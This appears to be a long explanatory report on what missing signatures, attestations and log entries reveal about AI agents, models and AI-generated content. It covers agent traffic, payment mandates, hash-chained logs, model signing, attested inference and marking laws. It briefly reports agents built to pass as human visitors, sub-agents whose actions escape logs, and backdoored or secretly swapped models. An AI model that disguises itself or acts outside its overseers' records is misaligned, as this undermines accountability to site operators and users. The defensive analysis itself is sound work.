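Estimates of automated traffic depend on which requests they include. Automated systems made 57.4% of requests for web content in June 2026, according to Cloudflare data reported by PPC Land. TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026), also using Cloudflare data, gives their share of all web requests as 35.5% for the third quarter. The second figure is probably lower because a person's browser makes many additional requests for the images and scripts on each page. Both figures include search eng crawlers and other simple bots as well as AI agents. Cloudflare's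 *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) calls AI agents the fastest-growing part of automated traffic.

### What an unsigned request shows

Meunier and Major write that a site receiving an unsigned request "has learned nothing about the sender". That is nearly true for an anonymous request. Suppose a site receives 1,000 requests, 574 of them automated, and a tenth of the automated ones are signed. Of the 943 unsigned requests, 517 are automated, so a missing signature lowers the chance that a request is automated only from 57% to 55%. Bots would have to sign about 96% of their requests before an unsigned request was 95% likely to come from a person.

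Site operators usually care more about whether a request is harmful. In the table, 100 of the 1,000 requests come from harmful bots, which we assume never identify themselves.

| Who proves their identity | People without proof | Harmless bots without proof | Harmful bots | Chance that a request without proof is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 426 | 474 | 100 | 10% |
| Half of harmless bots | 426 | 237 | 100 | 13% |
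| All harmless bots | 426 | 0 | 100 | 19% |
| All harmless bots and 95% of people | 21 | 0 | 100 | 82% |

Even if every harmless bot signed its requests, four in five unsigned requests would still be harmless, because people don't sign theirs. Photographs are different, because nearly every camera used honestly could in principle sign its images.

Meunier and Major's statement is too broad for requests that are labeled with a source. If a request is labeled as coming from the ChatGPT agent, and OpenAI signs every request that agent makes, a missing signature is strong evidence that the label is false. An email that fails authentication for a domain with a "reject" policy is suspicious for the same reason. The signature test is weaker for Google's agent because some of its genuine requests are unsigned.

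The draft makes a similar distinction for missing keys. If a site can load an agent's list of keys and a key isn't on it, the site must stop accepting that key, because operators withdraw a key by removing it from the list. If the list fails to load, the site must not treat the key as withdrawn, because the operator's server may be down.

### Refusing unsigned requests

A site can avoid guessing by requiring signatures for one service. Under the draft, it can answer an unsigned request with an error and ask the sender to sign. The shop could set up an ordering service for agents and refuse every unsigned order there. If the camera order had no signature, the shop would know it hadn't come through that service. But it might have come through the ordinary web pages, where the customer, her agent and a fraudster could all place orders without signing.

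If DataDome's estimate is right, a shop that requires signatures would lose business by turning away at least four in five AI agents, including many that work for paying customers. It can accept that loss on a new service that few people use yet, but it can hardly do so on its home page.

Sites that want to avoid agents face the same problem. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) reports Cloudflare's comparison of remotely hosted agents to older intermediaries such as VPNs, which also hide the user from the site. Sites could once block these intermediaries and ask people to switch them off. Cloudflare argues that this will stop working when most traffic comes from agents, although it doesn't predict when that will be.

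### Should people have to prove they are human?

In the table's last row, we can infer that a request without proof is probably harmful only because almost everyone else has supplied proof. One way to reach that level of adoption would be a credential showing that its holder is a real person, ideally without revealing their name.

The best argument for this is that sites are bad at guessing which visitors are bots. A University of Bamberg study cited by Fortune (2026) found that detection systems misclassified 7% to 15% of real traffic, leading to "soft blocks". They also miss agents that browse like people. According to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, the makers of at least six of 30 leading agents designed them to look like human visitors. A credential that 95% of people could use might inconvenience fewer people than guessing does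 now.

But if sites required the credential, the other 5% would lose access, and they would probably include a disproportionate number of people without identity documents or recent phones. Sites could also use signing keys tied to individuals to track people, which is why Meunier and Major warn against such keys. A good design could reduce the tracking, but someone would still have to decide who counts as a person and issue the credentials.

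The proof may not tell the shop whether the customer or her agent placed the order, because she could prove that she is human and then let her agent order the camera. A proof of personhood would be useful for an online petition that allows one signature per person, because it limits how many times anybody can sign. For a shop, it matters more whether the customer agreed to the purchase, and asking for evidence of that affects only buyers.

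Cloudflare already offers a more limited tool for dealing with abuse, called Hashed User ID. It lets a site act against a single account behind a shared agent without shutting out the agent's other users or requiring all visitors to prove anything.

### Did the user agree to the purchase?

Payment companies have built schemes that address this more directly. VentureBeat reports that Visa vets each agent before giving it a signing key for the Trusted Agent Protocol, which Visa launched in October 2025. According to Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol*, the agent signs its request to the merchant, who checks the signature with the agent's public key. The protocol uses the same signing standard as Web Bot Auth and has separate signatures for recognising the customer and for the payment. Visa makes the payment data optional, so a merchant may know that it is dealing with an approved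 agent without receiving that data.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), launched in September 2025, focuses on the user's permission. In the launch version, a user who is present when the agent shops signs a "cart mandate" listing the exact goods and price. If she wants the agent to buy later without her, she signs an "intent mandate" with conditions, such as one camera of a certain model for at most €350. Anyone who later compares that mandate with the order can see that a €400 camera exceeded her limit.

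If there is no mandate, the conclusion depends on whether the shop requires one. If mandates are optional, the customer may have agreed in some other way, such as by typing her card number into the website. If the shop accepts agents' orders only with a mandate and can't produce one for the camera order, either its check failed or the order didn't come through the agents' route. The shop then can't use the scheme to show that she agreed.

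### Deleting an entry from a log

The customer's other source of evidence is the agent's log. Suppose the log originally had five entries:

1. Searched for cameras
2. Opened the shop's website
3. Ordered a camera for €400
4. Saved the receipt
5. Reported back to the user

In a hash chain, each entry after the first also contains the hash of the entry before it:

h₁ = Hash(entry 1)

h₂ = Hash(entry 2, h₁)

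and so on up to h₅ = Hash(entry 5, h₄). If somebody deletes entry 3, the receipt entry still contains h₃, but the entry now in front of it has the hash h₂. The mismatch shows that something is missing.

That protects the log from somebody who can delete an entry but can't rewrite the later ones. The company that runs the log may be able to do both. Somebody can also delete the last entries without breaking the chain, because no later entry refers to them. To detect these changes, somebody outside the company needs to hold the latest hash.

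| What happened | Checking only the chain | Comparing it with h₅, held by an outside witness |
|---|---|---|
| Entry 3 disappeared | Detected | Detected |
| Entry 3 disappeared and somebody rebuilt entries 4 and 5 | Not detected | Detected |
| Entries 4 and 5 disappeared | Not detected | Detected |
| The order never reached the logger | Not detected | Not detected |

The witness could be an auditor or a public service. It needs only the hash, so it doesn't have to see what the agent did. If it receives a new hash every hour, up to an hour of entries at the end of the log may be unprotected. A hash that doesn't match shows that the log has changed but can't restore the missing entries.

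No hash chain can help with the last row, since an action that nobody recorded has no entry to protect.

### When a missing entry shows that nothing happened

Let r be the share of actions of a certain kind that reach the logger, and k the share of the resulting entries that survive until somebody looks. The log's coverage is then rk, and if the logger never invents an entry, the odds rule gives

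odds that it happened afterwards = odds before × (1 − rk)

Suppose all log entries survive and the customer thinks there is a 50% chance that her agent ordered the camera. If half of such orders reach the logger, finding no entry lowers the chance to 33%. If 95% do, it falls to about 5%. It reaches zero only if every such order reaches the logger and every entry survives.

Now suppose the agent can place orders by several routes. If route i carries a share wᵢ of the orders and the logger records a share lᵢ of those, then

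r = w₁l₁ + w₂l₂ + … + wₙlₙ

The shares w add up to 1, so r can equal 1 only if every route in use has complete logging. One unlogged route that carries 5% of orders limits r to 95%, however well the company protects the log. The limit could be lower for an order that somebody wanted to conceal, since such orders are unlikely to be spread across the routes like ordinary ones.

A missing log entry shows that an action didn't happen only if every route to the action's effect passes through the logger. Security engineers call this complete mediation, meaning that every access to something has to pass through a checkpoint. The logger must also write its entry before the action takes effect, and block the action if it can't write. Otherwise a crash could leave a payment without a record.

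A payment gateway can meet these conditions. Suppose a bank accepts payment orders from a company's account only if they carry a signature from one key, which only the gateway holds. The agent then has to ask the gateway to make any payment from that account. The gateway records each request, sends the latest hash to an auditor, and only then contacts the bank. If there is no entry for a €4,000 payment, the agent didn't make that payment from that account. It could still have used another account or a company credit card, so the conclusion covers only payments the gateway controls.

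The company can test this design against the bank's statement, which is a separate record of the same payments. If it picks 1,000 payments at random from the statement and finds a log entry for every one, the unlogged share is probably below 0.3%. A single payment without an entry would prove that there is another route for payments or that log entries are disappearing.

A general-purpose computer rarely meets the conditions. An agent working on one can run programs, edit files and use the network, and there are usually many ways to produce the same effect. A log of the agent's commands may show that it started a program without showing everything the program did. Other software and people may also be using the machine. A missing entry can still support a narrow claim. For example, if all outgoing traffic must pass through one logged connection, an unbroken log can show that the machine sent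 nothing to a particular website, but it can't show that the agent left a particular file alone.

In the dispute over the camera, the shop can more easily show that its records are complete. Its warehouse sends out cameras only through its order system, so its record of orders can be complete even if the shop knows nothing else about the agent. A missing entry in the agent's log can show that the agent didn't order the camera only if the agent had no way to place an order without logging it.

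### What agents' operators record

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) assesses three ways to find out what agents are doing: identifiers that show whether an agent is involved and which one, real-time monitoring, and activity logs. It describes identifiers as an extension of watermarks that can also cover an agent's use of outside services, such as ordering from a shop.

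Chan and colleagues also explain that what a log can show depends on who keeps it. The company that operates an agent can generally see all its outputs, although it may choose not to store them for privacy reasons. An outside service sees only the outputs that concern it. Agents can also create other agents to do some of the work, and Chan and colleagues say there is no good method for detecting this. If the first agent's log omits what these agents do, it won't include an order that one of them places.

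*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends logging the whole chain, including agents' messages to each other and their intermediate results. It also recommends giving each running copy of an agent a lasting identifier, so that investigators can tell otherwise identical copies apart. With only a company-wide signature, the shop might learn that an agent from a certain company placed the order, but not whether that agent was the customer's.

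Outsiders often can't find out which of these measures an agent has. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected public information on 30 widely used agents up to the end of 2025. By default, most didn't disclose that they were AI to users or to anyone else they dealt with. There was no public information for 135 of 240 entries on safety. Staufer and colleagues asked the companies to correct the Index, but only four provided substantive comments.

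In the Index, Staufer and colleagues wrote "None found" when they could find no public information about a feature, and "None" only when they had confirmed that it was absent. An agent marked "None found" for logging might therefore keep excellent private logs. But a customer who doesn't know what the log covers can't estimate r, and so can't tell how much a missing entry means.

The EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems, such as agents used in hiring or credit scoring, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers and the organisations using the systems will have to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of these systems. An amendment that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 moves it to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August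 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Once the duty applies, an operator with no log at all for last month will need to explain why. A single missing entry will be harder to interpret, because the Act requires a record only of events that help to identify risks and monitor the system, not of every action. An entry from nine months ago may also have been lawfully deleted. An ordinary shopping agent probably doesn't count as high-risk, so the customer with the camera would have to rely on whatever log the agent's operator chose to keep.

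## Is an unsigned or unattested AI model a reason for suspicion?

An agent's log may show what the agent did, but not which AI model made the decisions. Suppose a hospital chooses an open-weight model to summarise doctors' notes. If it downloads the model and runs it on its own computers, it can check the files for the publisher's signature. If it pays a company to run the model, it never sees the files, but it can request proof from the company's server of which model is running.

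Unsigned files are normal on most sites where people share models, so a missing signature is little reason for suspicion unless the supposed publisher signs everything. A company's refusal to prove what it is running is a stronger reason, but only if similar companies could and would prove it.

### How a publisher signs a model

A model usually comes as several files. They include the weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training, a configuration file, and a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a format for signing them together. (OpenSSF is the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group.) The publisher's software hashes every file, signs the list of hashes, and saves the result as a separate signature file:

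signature = Sign(private key, [Hash(file 1), Hash(file 2), …, Hash(file n)])

The publisher can sign with a key of its own or use Sigstore, which doesn't require it to guard a key for years. With Sigstore, the publisher logs in to an existing account and receives a short-lived certificate that names the account. Sigstore also records the identity and the signature in a public log, as *Sentry* (2025) explains. The publisher can search that log for signatures someone else made in its name. The log doesn't list unsigned models, and publishers who use their own keys may not appear in it.

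A valid signature shows who published the files and that nobody has changed them since. It doesn't show that the model is safe or free of backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers. In a draft proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif points out that a signature on the files also doesn't cover where the training data came from or what the model later produces. The signer may not have trained the model, as in NVIDIA's example of a signed model, Llama 3.1, which Meta made.

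### How many models have signatures?

According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed every model it publishes in NGC, its online catalogue, since March 2025. Any recent NVIDIA release from NGC should therefore have a signature. If a hospital is given a file described as one of these releases, it can download the signature from the catalogue and check the file against it. If the catalogue has no signature for the file, that description is probably false. Copying a model file doesn't normally change its bytes, so losing a valid signature in transit is a smaller problem than it is for photographs.

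OpenSSF also describes a prototype for Kaggle, Google's site for data scientists, that signs models automatically when people upload them.

There seems to be no published count of signed models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. The nearest figure dates from 2023 and covers signed commits, the individual changes people make to a model's files, rather than signed models. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024) found that about 1,240 of 2.02 million commits that year had a signature, and only 296 of those signatures were valid.

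Ordinary software offers more recent comparisons. Programmers download reusable code from package registries, and many registries now accept build attestations, which are signed records of the automated process that produced a package. PyPI (2025), the registry for Python, reports the share of uploads that include attestations. Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, checked the latest version of each package in four registries. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, studied regularly updated packages.

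| Registry | What the figure covers | Share with a signature or build attestation |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Commits, 2023 | 0.06% |
| Docker Hub (packaged applications) | Versions, 2023 | 1.0% |
| Maven Central (Java) | Files, 2023 | 97.1% |
| PyPI (Python) | Files, 2023 | 0.2% |
| PyPI | Uploads, 2025 | 17% |
| npm (JavaScript) | Popular packages with regular releases, 2024–26 | 51% |
| npm | Random packages with regular releases, 2024–26 | 26% |
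| crates.io, npm, PyPI, RubyGems | Latest version of every package, 2026 | 2.0% to 6.6% |

PyPI's 17% is compatible with the 2.0% to 6.6% in the last row because busy projects account for many uploads and are probably more likely to use attestations. At 17% coverage, a missing attestation multiplies the odds of a fake by at most 1.2.

Maven Central is the only registry in the 2024 study that required signatures. With 97.1% coverage, a missing signature could multiply the odds by 34. But only 73% of its signatures from 2023 passed verification, mostly because of expired or missing keys, so verifiable coverage was about 71% and the multiplier was at most 3.4. The requirement also makes attackers sign, which they can do with their own keys.

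Schorlemmer and colleagues found no evidence that well-known attacks persuaded people to sign. Registry policy did make a difference, and so did having signed before. Outside Maven, a package with one signed release was about 40 times as likely as usual to sign a later one.

Solarin and colleagues found that packages with build attestations were much easier to rebuild from their source code. The information recorded in the attestations added at most 3.6 percentage points to the share of packages they could verify. Most of the advantage came from the working habits of the projects that use attestations. An unattested package is therefore more likely to come from a project with untidy release practices, but that is not evidence of an attack.

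### Has the publisher signed before?

A missing signature deserves more attention if the publisher signed earlier releases. *Why pylock.toml includes digital attestations* tells Python programmers that "something bad probably happened" if a package's attestation details disappear in an update.

Since November 2025, pnpm, a tool for installing JavaScript packages, has offered a setting that applies this idea automatically. The setting blocks any release with weaker evidence of origin than an earlier release of the same package. Santos-Grueiro tested it on current packages and on 41 malicious releases from 12 real attacks that used stolen credentials.

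The setting would have stopped 17 of the 41. It could not have protected packages that had never had such evidence, and in a wider census only 17.5% of attacked packages had any. The attackers could also have got 15 of the 17 through by adding their own evidence.

It also blocked honest releases. The latest versions of 16 of the 1,000 most popular packages failed to install, 14 of them because of a single security fix. A maintainer had manually published the fix for an older version of a package called semver. The release lacked the attestation that newer versions carried, so the software could not distinguish it from a theft.

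Waiting worked better in this sample. Most of the malicious releases were online for only a few hours, so a rule against installing anything less than a day old would have blocked 36 of the 41, and a seven-day rule would have blocked 40. The hospital has less reason to hurry than a programmer who needs a security fix. It can wait a week before adopting a new model, and it can ask why if a publisher that normally signs its models has released one unsigned.

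### Copies that lose the original signature

Even if every company that trains models signed them, many files on Hugging Face would still have no valid signature. People fine-tune models on new data, merge several into one, and compress them to run on smaller computers. Each of these modifications changes the file's bytes, so the original signature no longer matches.

*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that 29.6% of 1.92 million models on Hugging Face name another model as their base. If publishers signed every model except these, coverage would be about 70%, and a missing signature would multiply the odds of a fake by at most 3.4. The real limit may be lower, because some publishers don't name the model they started from.

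The people who make the copies can raise this ceiling by signing them. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most-downloaded collections of model files in GGUF, a format popular for running compressed models on personal computers. These collections came from only 61 publishers, so if a few dozen publishers signed their files, signatures could cover a large share of what people use.

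A new signature on a compressed model would show only who compressed it. Someone who inserted a backdoor while compressing the model could also sign the result. To confirm that the copy came from the original, a checker has to repeat the compression and see whether she gets exactly the same bytes.

None of the 198 collections recorded enough about how its publisher had made the files for a checker to do this reliably. Liu and Tsai tried with eight files from four collections and reproduced one using only the information on the download pages. They reproduced seven on a standard PC processor after adding two missing details: how strongly the publisher had compressed each part of the model, and a compiler setting that affects rounding.

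The compiler setting matters because compression software chooses a scale for each small block of weights, and tiny rounding differences can change which scale it chooses. Two honest people with different computers can therefore get different files from the same model. When Liu and Tsai fixed the setting, their two test machines produced identical files with no measurable loss of quality.

An exact match is strong evidence that nobody tampered with the compression, although the compressed model would still contain any backdoor in the original. An honest publisher may have used a different compiler, so a mismatch is currently weak evidence of tampering. Liu and Tsai want publishers to sign a list of everything that went into the compression, which would make a mismatch stronger evidence.

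The hospital can avoid the problem by downloading a signed original and compressing it itself.

### Asking a service to prove what it runs

If the hospital pays a company to run the model, a signature on the files doesn't help, because the company could charge for a large model and answer with a cheaper one. Attestation lets the hospital check the server directly.

1. The hospital's software sends the server a fresh random number.
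2. Secure hardware in the server signs a statement that contains the number, a measurement of the software and weights it has loaded, and a new public key. The measurement is a hash, and the matching private key stays inside the secure part of the machine.
3. The hospital's software checks the signature against the hardware maker's certificate, confirms the number, and compares the measurement with a published value.
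4. It encrypts the doctors' notes with the public key, so that only the machine it has just checked can read them.

The random number stops the company from replaying an old statement. Without the last step, the company could answer the challenge with a properly configured machine and send the notes to a different one.

The published value has to come from somebody the hospital trusts. For an open-weight model, the hospital can download the signed files and compute their hashes itself. For a closed model, it has to accept a value from the developer or an outside evaluator who tested that version. A match then shows that the company is running the same version, though the hospital still can't inspect it. The software that loads the model must also be open to inspection, or the hospital won't know what the measurement represents.

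Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, observe that attestation moves the hospital's trust from the company to the hardware maker. They measured the slowdown on an NVIDIA H100 chip running a small Llama model. For a single user, the secure mode reduced output by 15%, from 117 to 99 tokens a second. With 64 requests at once, which is closer to how companies run models, it reduced total output by less than 3%.

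### What a refusal tells you

The hospital can ask every company it is considering for a signature and will know which ones refuse, whereas an editor who finds an unsigned photo online often has nobody to ask.

Suppose the hospital thinks there is a 10% chance that a company would secretly use a cheaper model, and that no company doing so could pass the check. If 80% of honest companies provide attestations, a refusal raises that chance to 36%. If only 10% do, a refusal raises it to 11%.

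How many companies could comply depends on their equipment. Cai and colleagues say NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell chips support the secure mode. A company with older chips may be honest but unable to comply, like the photographers without signing cameras. A company that advertises H100s, which are Hopper chips, can't give that excuse, and expense is a weak excuse because the secure mode adds little cost on busy servers. But the company may not have built the software, and in 2025 Cai and colleagues considered adoption by providers the main obstacle.

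They did count how many companies offered a simpler kind of openness. Some services return log probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each word, and a customer can compare these with those from a genuine copy. In March 2025, seven of eleven providers returned at least some. If all eleven were honest, then four in eleven honest providers refused, so a refusal would have multiplied the odds of cheating by at most 11/4, or 2.75. Providers also have an innocent reason to refuse, since researchers have used log probabilities to extract information about closed models.

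The hospital can use its own shortlist to estimate what share of suppliers with suitable chips provide attestation. If eight out of ten do, it should question the other two. If only one does, the nine refusals are very weak evidence of dishonesty.

### Testing the answers instead

Without an attestation, a customer can look for signs that the answers came from another model. The simplest test is to ask the model what it is, but Cai and colleagues could often defeat this with a hidden instruction telling the model to say it was Llama. Standard exams don't help much in detecting compressed models, which score nearly the same as the originals. One 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 78.2% on a general knowledge test, and a compressed version scored 77.8%. A dishonest company could also recognise well-known exam questions and send only those to the real model.

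Model equality testing, which Gao, Liang and Guestrin proposed in 2024, compares a set of answers from the service with a set from a genuine copy. The similarity of two answers is the number of positions at which they have the same token. The test then calculates

difference = (average similarity within set 1) + (average similarity within set 2) − 2 × (average similarity between the sets)

If both sets came from the same model, the result should be close to zero. The tester repeatedly shuffles the answers between the sets and recalculates the result to find out how large a difference could arise by chance.

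Cai and colleagues tested whether this would catch companies that secretly use a compressed version of a model. For a smaller model, the test caught fewer than 20% of cases even when the compressed version answered every request. It did better with a larger model. But when the compressed version answered only a fifth of the requests, the detection rate fell to about 5%, the same as the test's false alarm rate.

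Companies run the same model with different software and settings, some of them undisclosed, and these legitimate differences also cause false alarms. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposed a test that checks how each answer ranks among answers from a genuine copy of the model. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, adapted this test and one other to tolerate a range of legitimate settings. After that change, neither test could detect a company that used a different model for one request in ten, at least with 200 short answers.

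TokenRhythm's test measures how surprising each answer would be if the advertised model had written it. It first adjusts for settings that shift all the answers together, then counts the answers that are still more than three standard deviations above typical. An audit of 200 requests costs less than 16 cents in fees to the service. The highest false alarm rate was 6.9% across 26 services the company considered honest. When one request in ten was swapped to another model, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of the 16 settings tested.

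The other three settings matter because a dishonest company can choose its substitute. The table covers services that advertise Qwen3.8-27B, with 200 answers of ordinary length. In each row, the customer starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the company is swapping in that row's substitute for one request in ten.

| Substitute | Chance that the test detects it | A 10% suspicion falls, after a pass, to |
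|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Almost 100% | Below 0.1% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from an outside provider | 69% | 3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer's platform | 0% | 10% |

The last two rows involve the same older model on different platforms, and in one of them a pass gives no reassurance. An alarm is more informative. With the middle row's detection rate and a false alarm rate of 0.2%, the highest in that setting, an alarm would raise the suspicion from 10% to about 97%.

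The company evaluated its own product on artificial mixtures of answers, so its results may be optimistic. The test needs the advertised model's weights, so it can't be used on closed models. It also treats some differences in numerical precision as legitimate. It suits a customer who wants occasional cheap checks on an open-weight service and can follow up an alarm by asking questions.

### No attestation, no use

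The hospital can also limit itself to services that pass an attestation check. Its software would not send notes until the server had passed. This protects the hospital from the first day, even if no other customer asks for an attestation, because it no longer needs to work out what a service's refusal to provide one means.

The rule makes sense if the hospital has several suitable suppliers that can comply and a trustworthy measurement to compare with the server's. The hospital also needs a plan for updates. When a supplier changes its software, the measurement changes, so somebody must check and publish the new value before the update or the summaries will stop.

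The hospital can have good reason to pay for attestation even if it doesn't believe that most suppliers cheat. Suppose the attested service costs €10,000 more a year, and the hospital puts the chance of a secret swap at 10%. Requiring attestation is then worth the extra money if a swap would do more than €100,000 of harm. A student who uses a chatbot to plan meals would have no reason to pay extra, because a swap would do little harm.

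The hospital can accept a downloaded model only if a publisher on its own list has signed it. Accepting any valid signature would be too weak, because an attacker can sign too. If the hospital's staff fine-tune or compress a model, they should sign the result with the hospital's key, and the servers should check that signature each time they load the model. Nearly all the models in the hospital could then be signed, so an unsigned one on its servers would be a good reason to call the security team.

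Staff will sometimes need exceptions, as users of the pnpm setting do. Santos-Grueiro found that 37% of 4,516 public software projects with the setting exempted some releases. Some exempted a whole package, which can let in a later attack. For example, pnpm blocked a legitimate release of axios, and anyone who responded by exempting the whole package would also have let in the attacker's next version. The hospital should therefore exempt only one exact file by its hash, never everything from a publisher.

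A regulator could set a similar rule for a narrow use, such as models that help choose medical treatments. It would be most useful where somebody has already tested a particular version, since attestation can show that hospitals are using that version and not a cheaper one. But a supplier that can't comply may lose its whole market, rather than the one customer it would lose under a single hospital's rule. If only one company could comply, the rule would give it a monopoly, so the regulator should find out what suppliers can provide before setting a deadline.

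## Can the law make marking common enough, and who loses if silence counts against them?

Voluntary signing tends to stall before a missing signature means much, so lawmakers have begun to require marks. The EU, California and China have rules for AI-generated content, and California has also passed a law covering cameras. Under these laws, most of what mainstream AI generators produce could soon carry a mark. Marking most genuine photographs will take much longer, and the laws will have little effect on people who set out to deceive.

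The EU entries in the table follow DLA Piper's *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency* (2026). The California entries follow Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) and the text of the latest amendments, published by CalMatters (2026) and in GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026).

| Who must act | What they must do | From |
|---|---|---|
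| EU: makers of AI generators | Mark images, audio, video and text so that software can detect them | 2 August 2026 (2 December for systems already on the market) |
| EU: organisations that publish AI content | Visibly label deepfakes and some text on matters of public interest | 2 August 2026 |
| California: makers of AI generators | Put a hidden mark in images, audio and video | 2 August 2026 |
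| California: sites that host AI models | Not knowingly offer generators that lack the hidden mark | 1 January 2027 |
| California: platforms with over 2 million monthly users | Detect, display and preserve provenance data | 1 January 2027 |
| California: makers of cameras, phones and recorders | Add a hidden mark by default on new devices | 1 January 2028 |
| China: platforms | Check uploads for marks and label AI content | 1 September 2025 |

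### Two layers of marks in Europe

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires AI outputs to carry marks that are effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible. Regulators can fine a company that doesn't comply up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The Act exempts AI features that only help with standard editing or that don't substantially alter what the user supplied. DLA Piper points out that nobody has drawn this line precisely. A tool that removes a blemish is probably exempt, but one that invents detail to sharpen a blurred face may not be. A photo with some AI editing could therefore lawfully have no AI mark. A newspaper can also leave the visible label off an AI-written article if a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it.

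A voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. No single technique meets all four requirements, so the Code asks for two layers of marking on most content, signed metadata and an invisible watermark. One layer is enough for plain text, which can't carry metadata. Companies must also offer a detector, normally for free, and forbid users from removing marks. By 2 February 2027, they must have a way for watermark detection to work across companies. If that succeeds, an editor could run one check instead of one for each company.

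By 18 November 2026, 103 organisations had signed the section for makers of generators, and 266 had signed at least one section, according to the European Commission. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the generator section. The list of signatories to that section doesn't include Midjourney, xAI, Runway, Stability AI, Adobe, Amazon, Apple, ElevenLabs, ByteDance, Alibaba or DeepSeek.

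Companies that haven't signed still have to obey Article 50 if they offer generators in the EU. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, the Code adds no duties beyond those in the Act. A company's absence from the list is weak evidence that its output is unmarked. Apple and ElevenLabs use Google's SynthID watermark, for example, and Adobe's software adds Content Credentials.

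### California covers the whole route

California first applied its rules only to generators with more than a million monthly users. An amendment called SB 1000 removed that threshold on 30 September 2026, with immediate effect. The hidden mark must identify the company, the system and its version, and the time, and it must be "extraordinarily difficult to remove". The law does not cover text or services that offer only video games not made by users. Until 2029, it also exempts systems designed mainly as assistive technology for disabled people.

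The penalty is $5,000 per violation per day, so one continuing violation would cost about $1.8 million a year. The EU's maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €10 billion is €300 million.

SB 1000 also dropped a requirement to offer users a visible label. The bill's author, quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026), worried that visible labels imply that "unlabeled content is authentic". Experiments on implied authenticity give that worry some support. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy objected that visible labels are still the easiest way for consumers to learn where content came from.

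Visible information will come back in January anyway, because large platforms must then show whether a file's provenance data identifies it as AI-generated or as captured by a device. They must also make clear whether a file has any provenance data. A notice in a details panel might satisfy this duty without making ordinary photographs look suspicious.

The ban on stripping provenance data could matter more than the display rules. When The Washington Post posted a test video on eight platforms in 2025, all eight removed the credentials. From January, large platforms may not knowingly remove credentials if preserving them is technically feasible. A platform that resizes a picture would also need to sign the resized copy, because the old manifest would no longer match it.

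The ban covers only data that complies or works with widely adopted specifications from an established standards body. Apple built Reference Image outside C2PA, so platforms may be free to discard its proofs.

### Giving silence a legal meaning

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content set out how platforms should handle a file with no mark. The platform first checks the metadata and, if it identifies the file as AI-generated, labels the file accordingly. If the metadata contains no such mark but the user declares that AI made the file, the platform labels it as possibly AI-generated. If there is neither a metadata mark nor a declaration, but the platform finds a visible AI label or other traces of generation, it can label the file as "suspected" AI content.

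Missing metadata is therefore not enough for a "suspected" label. It only leads to further tests, which is sensible when so many genuine files have no metadata. The label's accuracy then depends on the platform's detector. Suppose a platform checks 1,000 posts with no mark or declaration, 100 of them AI-made, using a detector that is right 76% of the time for both kinds. The best detector in tests by Hashmi and colleagues had that accuracy on 2026 generators. The platform would flag 76 AI posts and 216 genuine ones, so about three in four "suspected" labels would be wrong. A more cautious detector would flag fewer genuine posts but miss more AI-made ones.

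By contrast, India has since February 2026 required the largest social networks to ask users whether their uploads are synthetic, and to use technical measures to check the answers. An unlabelled post then comes with the user's statement that AI didn't make it. A forger can lie, but a false statement gives the platform a clearer reason to close his account than a missing label would.

### Who will stay outside

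These laws may reach small honest companies most easily. California lets them send users to another firm's checking tool, and about half of the roughly 190 organisations that had signed the EU's Code by the end of July were small or recent companies. According to the California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1*, the chairs of the group that drafted the EU's marking rules describe those rules as aligned with California's, so one marking system for pictures and sound may satisfy both. Laws can also make marking more common outside the places they cover, as Anthropic's decision to watermark Claude's text worldwide shows.

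Marking is much harder to enforce for open-weight models. In California, if a company learns that an identifiable licensee has disabled the mark, it has 72 hours to end the licence or send a warning. The licensee then has 96 hours to restore the mark or stop using the system. But as Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains, the company has no duty to monitor its licensees. It will rarely learn about someone who downloads a model and switches off the watermark on their own computer.

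The rule for hosting sites may remove some generators that don't mark their outputs from the best-known sites. But it can't stop users from deleting the marking step after they download a model, or from getting the model somewhere else. The provision that counts each day as a separate violation also doesn't apply to hosting sites, though they are the businesses best placed to limit access to these models.

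A small foreign website falls under the law once Californians can use it, but state lawyers can do little against an operator with no staff or money in California. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2713* (2026) describes people using open-source models to build "nudification" sites, which make fake nude pictures of real people. Such sites received over 200 million visits in the first half of 2024. Their operators already risk prosecution, so a fine for a missing watermark is unlikely to change their behavior much. Since 2 December 2026 the EU has prohibited AI systems used to make such images without consent, although WITNESS warns in *News and Events* that the ban is still hard to enforce.

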